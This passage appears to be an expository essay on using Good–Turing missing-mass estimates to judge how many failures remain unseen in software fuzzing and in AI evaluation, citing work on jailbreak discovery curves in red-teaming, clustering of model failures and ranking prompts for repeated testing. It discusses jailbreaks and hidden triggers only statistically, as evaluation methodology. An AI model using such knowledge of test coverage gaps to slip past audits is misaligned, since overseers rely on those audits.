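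*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee for independent samples. With 95% confidence, the estimate is within 16 percentage points of the truth for 1,000 samples and within 5 points for 10,000. The typical error is much smaller, since chance could easily have produced 8 or 16 single occurrences instead of 12. But an auditor would need about 26 million samples to guarantee an estimate within 0.1 points with the same confidence.

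Marcel Böhme brought the idea to software testing in *STADS* (2018), whose name stands for software testing and analysis as discovery of species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that a *fuzzer*, a program that generates test inputs automatically, samples inputs much as an ecologist samples animals. The "species" can be any kind of program behaviour the tester wants to track, and one input can belong to several. The Good–Turing estimate gives the probability that the next input will reveal a new species, which helps the tester decide whether to continue.

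### Counting failure types in AI tests

Recent work on AI uses related methods, though often for slightly different questions. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which covers machine learning on sensor devices, extends Good–Turing to include conditions that occurred too rarely in testing for a reliable result, as well as those that never occurred. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) compares estimators on 15 answers by a language model to the same question, with the probability of unseen meanings set at 21%. Two standard methods for estimating the number of unseen types gave figures that were too high, because they count every type that exists, not just those likely to appear in the next few samples.

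In *red-teaming*, testers attack a model to find its failures. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots the share of harmful scenarios in which testers have found a jailbreak against the number of strategies they have tried. The paper uses survival analysis, a set of methods for studying how long something takes to happen. The curve ends when the testing budget runs out, and it doesn't estimate how many other strategies would work.

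Applying Good–Turing to red-teaming would require independent samples from a fixed distribution, but attackers learn from one another. If people in a contest like Gray Swan's copy a successful jailbreak, its type occurs many times and fewer types occur only once. The estimate of the missing mass then falls even though nobody has explored anything new. A trigger absent from the test distribution also contributes nothing to the missing mass, however common it is in real use.

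The estimate also depends on how the auditor groups failures. Suppose 40 failures, all worded differently, fall into five topics with several examples each. If the auditor treats each topic as a type, no type occurs only once, so the estimated share of new types among future failures is zero. If each wording is a separate type, all 40 types occur once and the estimate is 100%.

*ProbeLLM* (2026) groups failures into clusters automatically and finds a correlation of 0.864 between a model's error rate and its number of clusters. It takes this as evidence that models with more errors fail in more varied ways. But a larger sample of failures will usually contain more types even if the underlying variety is the same, just as an ecologist who catches more animals will usually find more species.

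Even a good estimate of the missing mass doesn't show how serious the unseen failures are. A missing mass of 0.12% could come from a hundred harmless quirks or from one way to get instructions for a weapon.

Structure in the results can still help an auditor decide which prompts to test further. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes ranking prompts that have passed a few tries each by how likely they are to fail later, based on the results for other prompts. Suppose two prompts each pass five tries, although one fails 10% of the time and the other 0.1%. Another 100 tries would almost certainly reveal a failure on the first, but would have only about a 10% chance of revealing one on the second. If failures follow some pattern across prompts, the ranking directs more tries to prompts like the first. If they don't, the auditor has used some tries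 on the wrong prompts but hasn't certified anything false.
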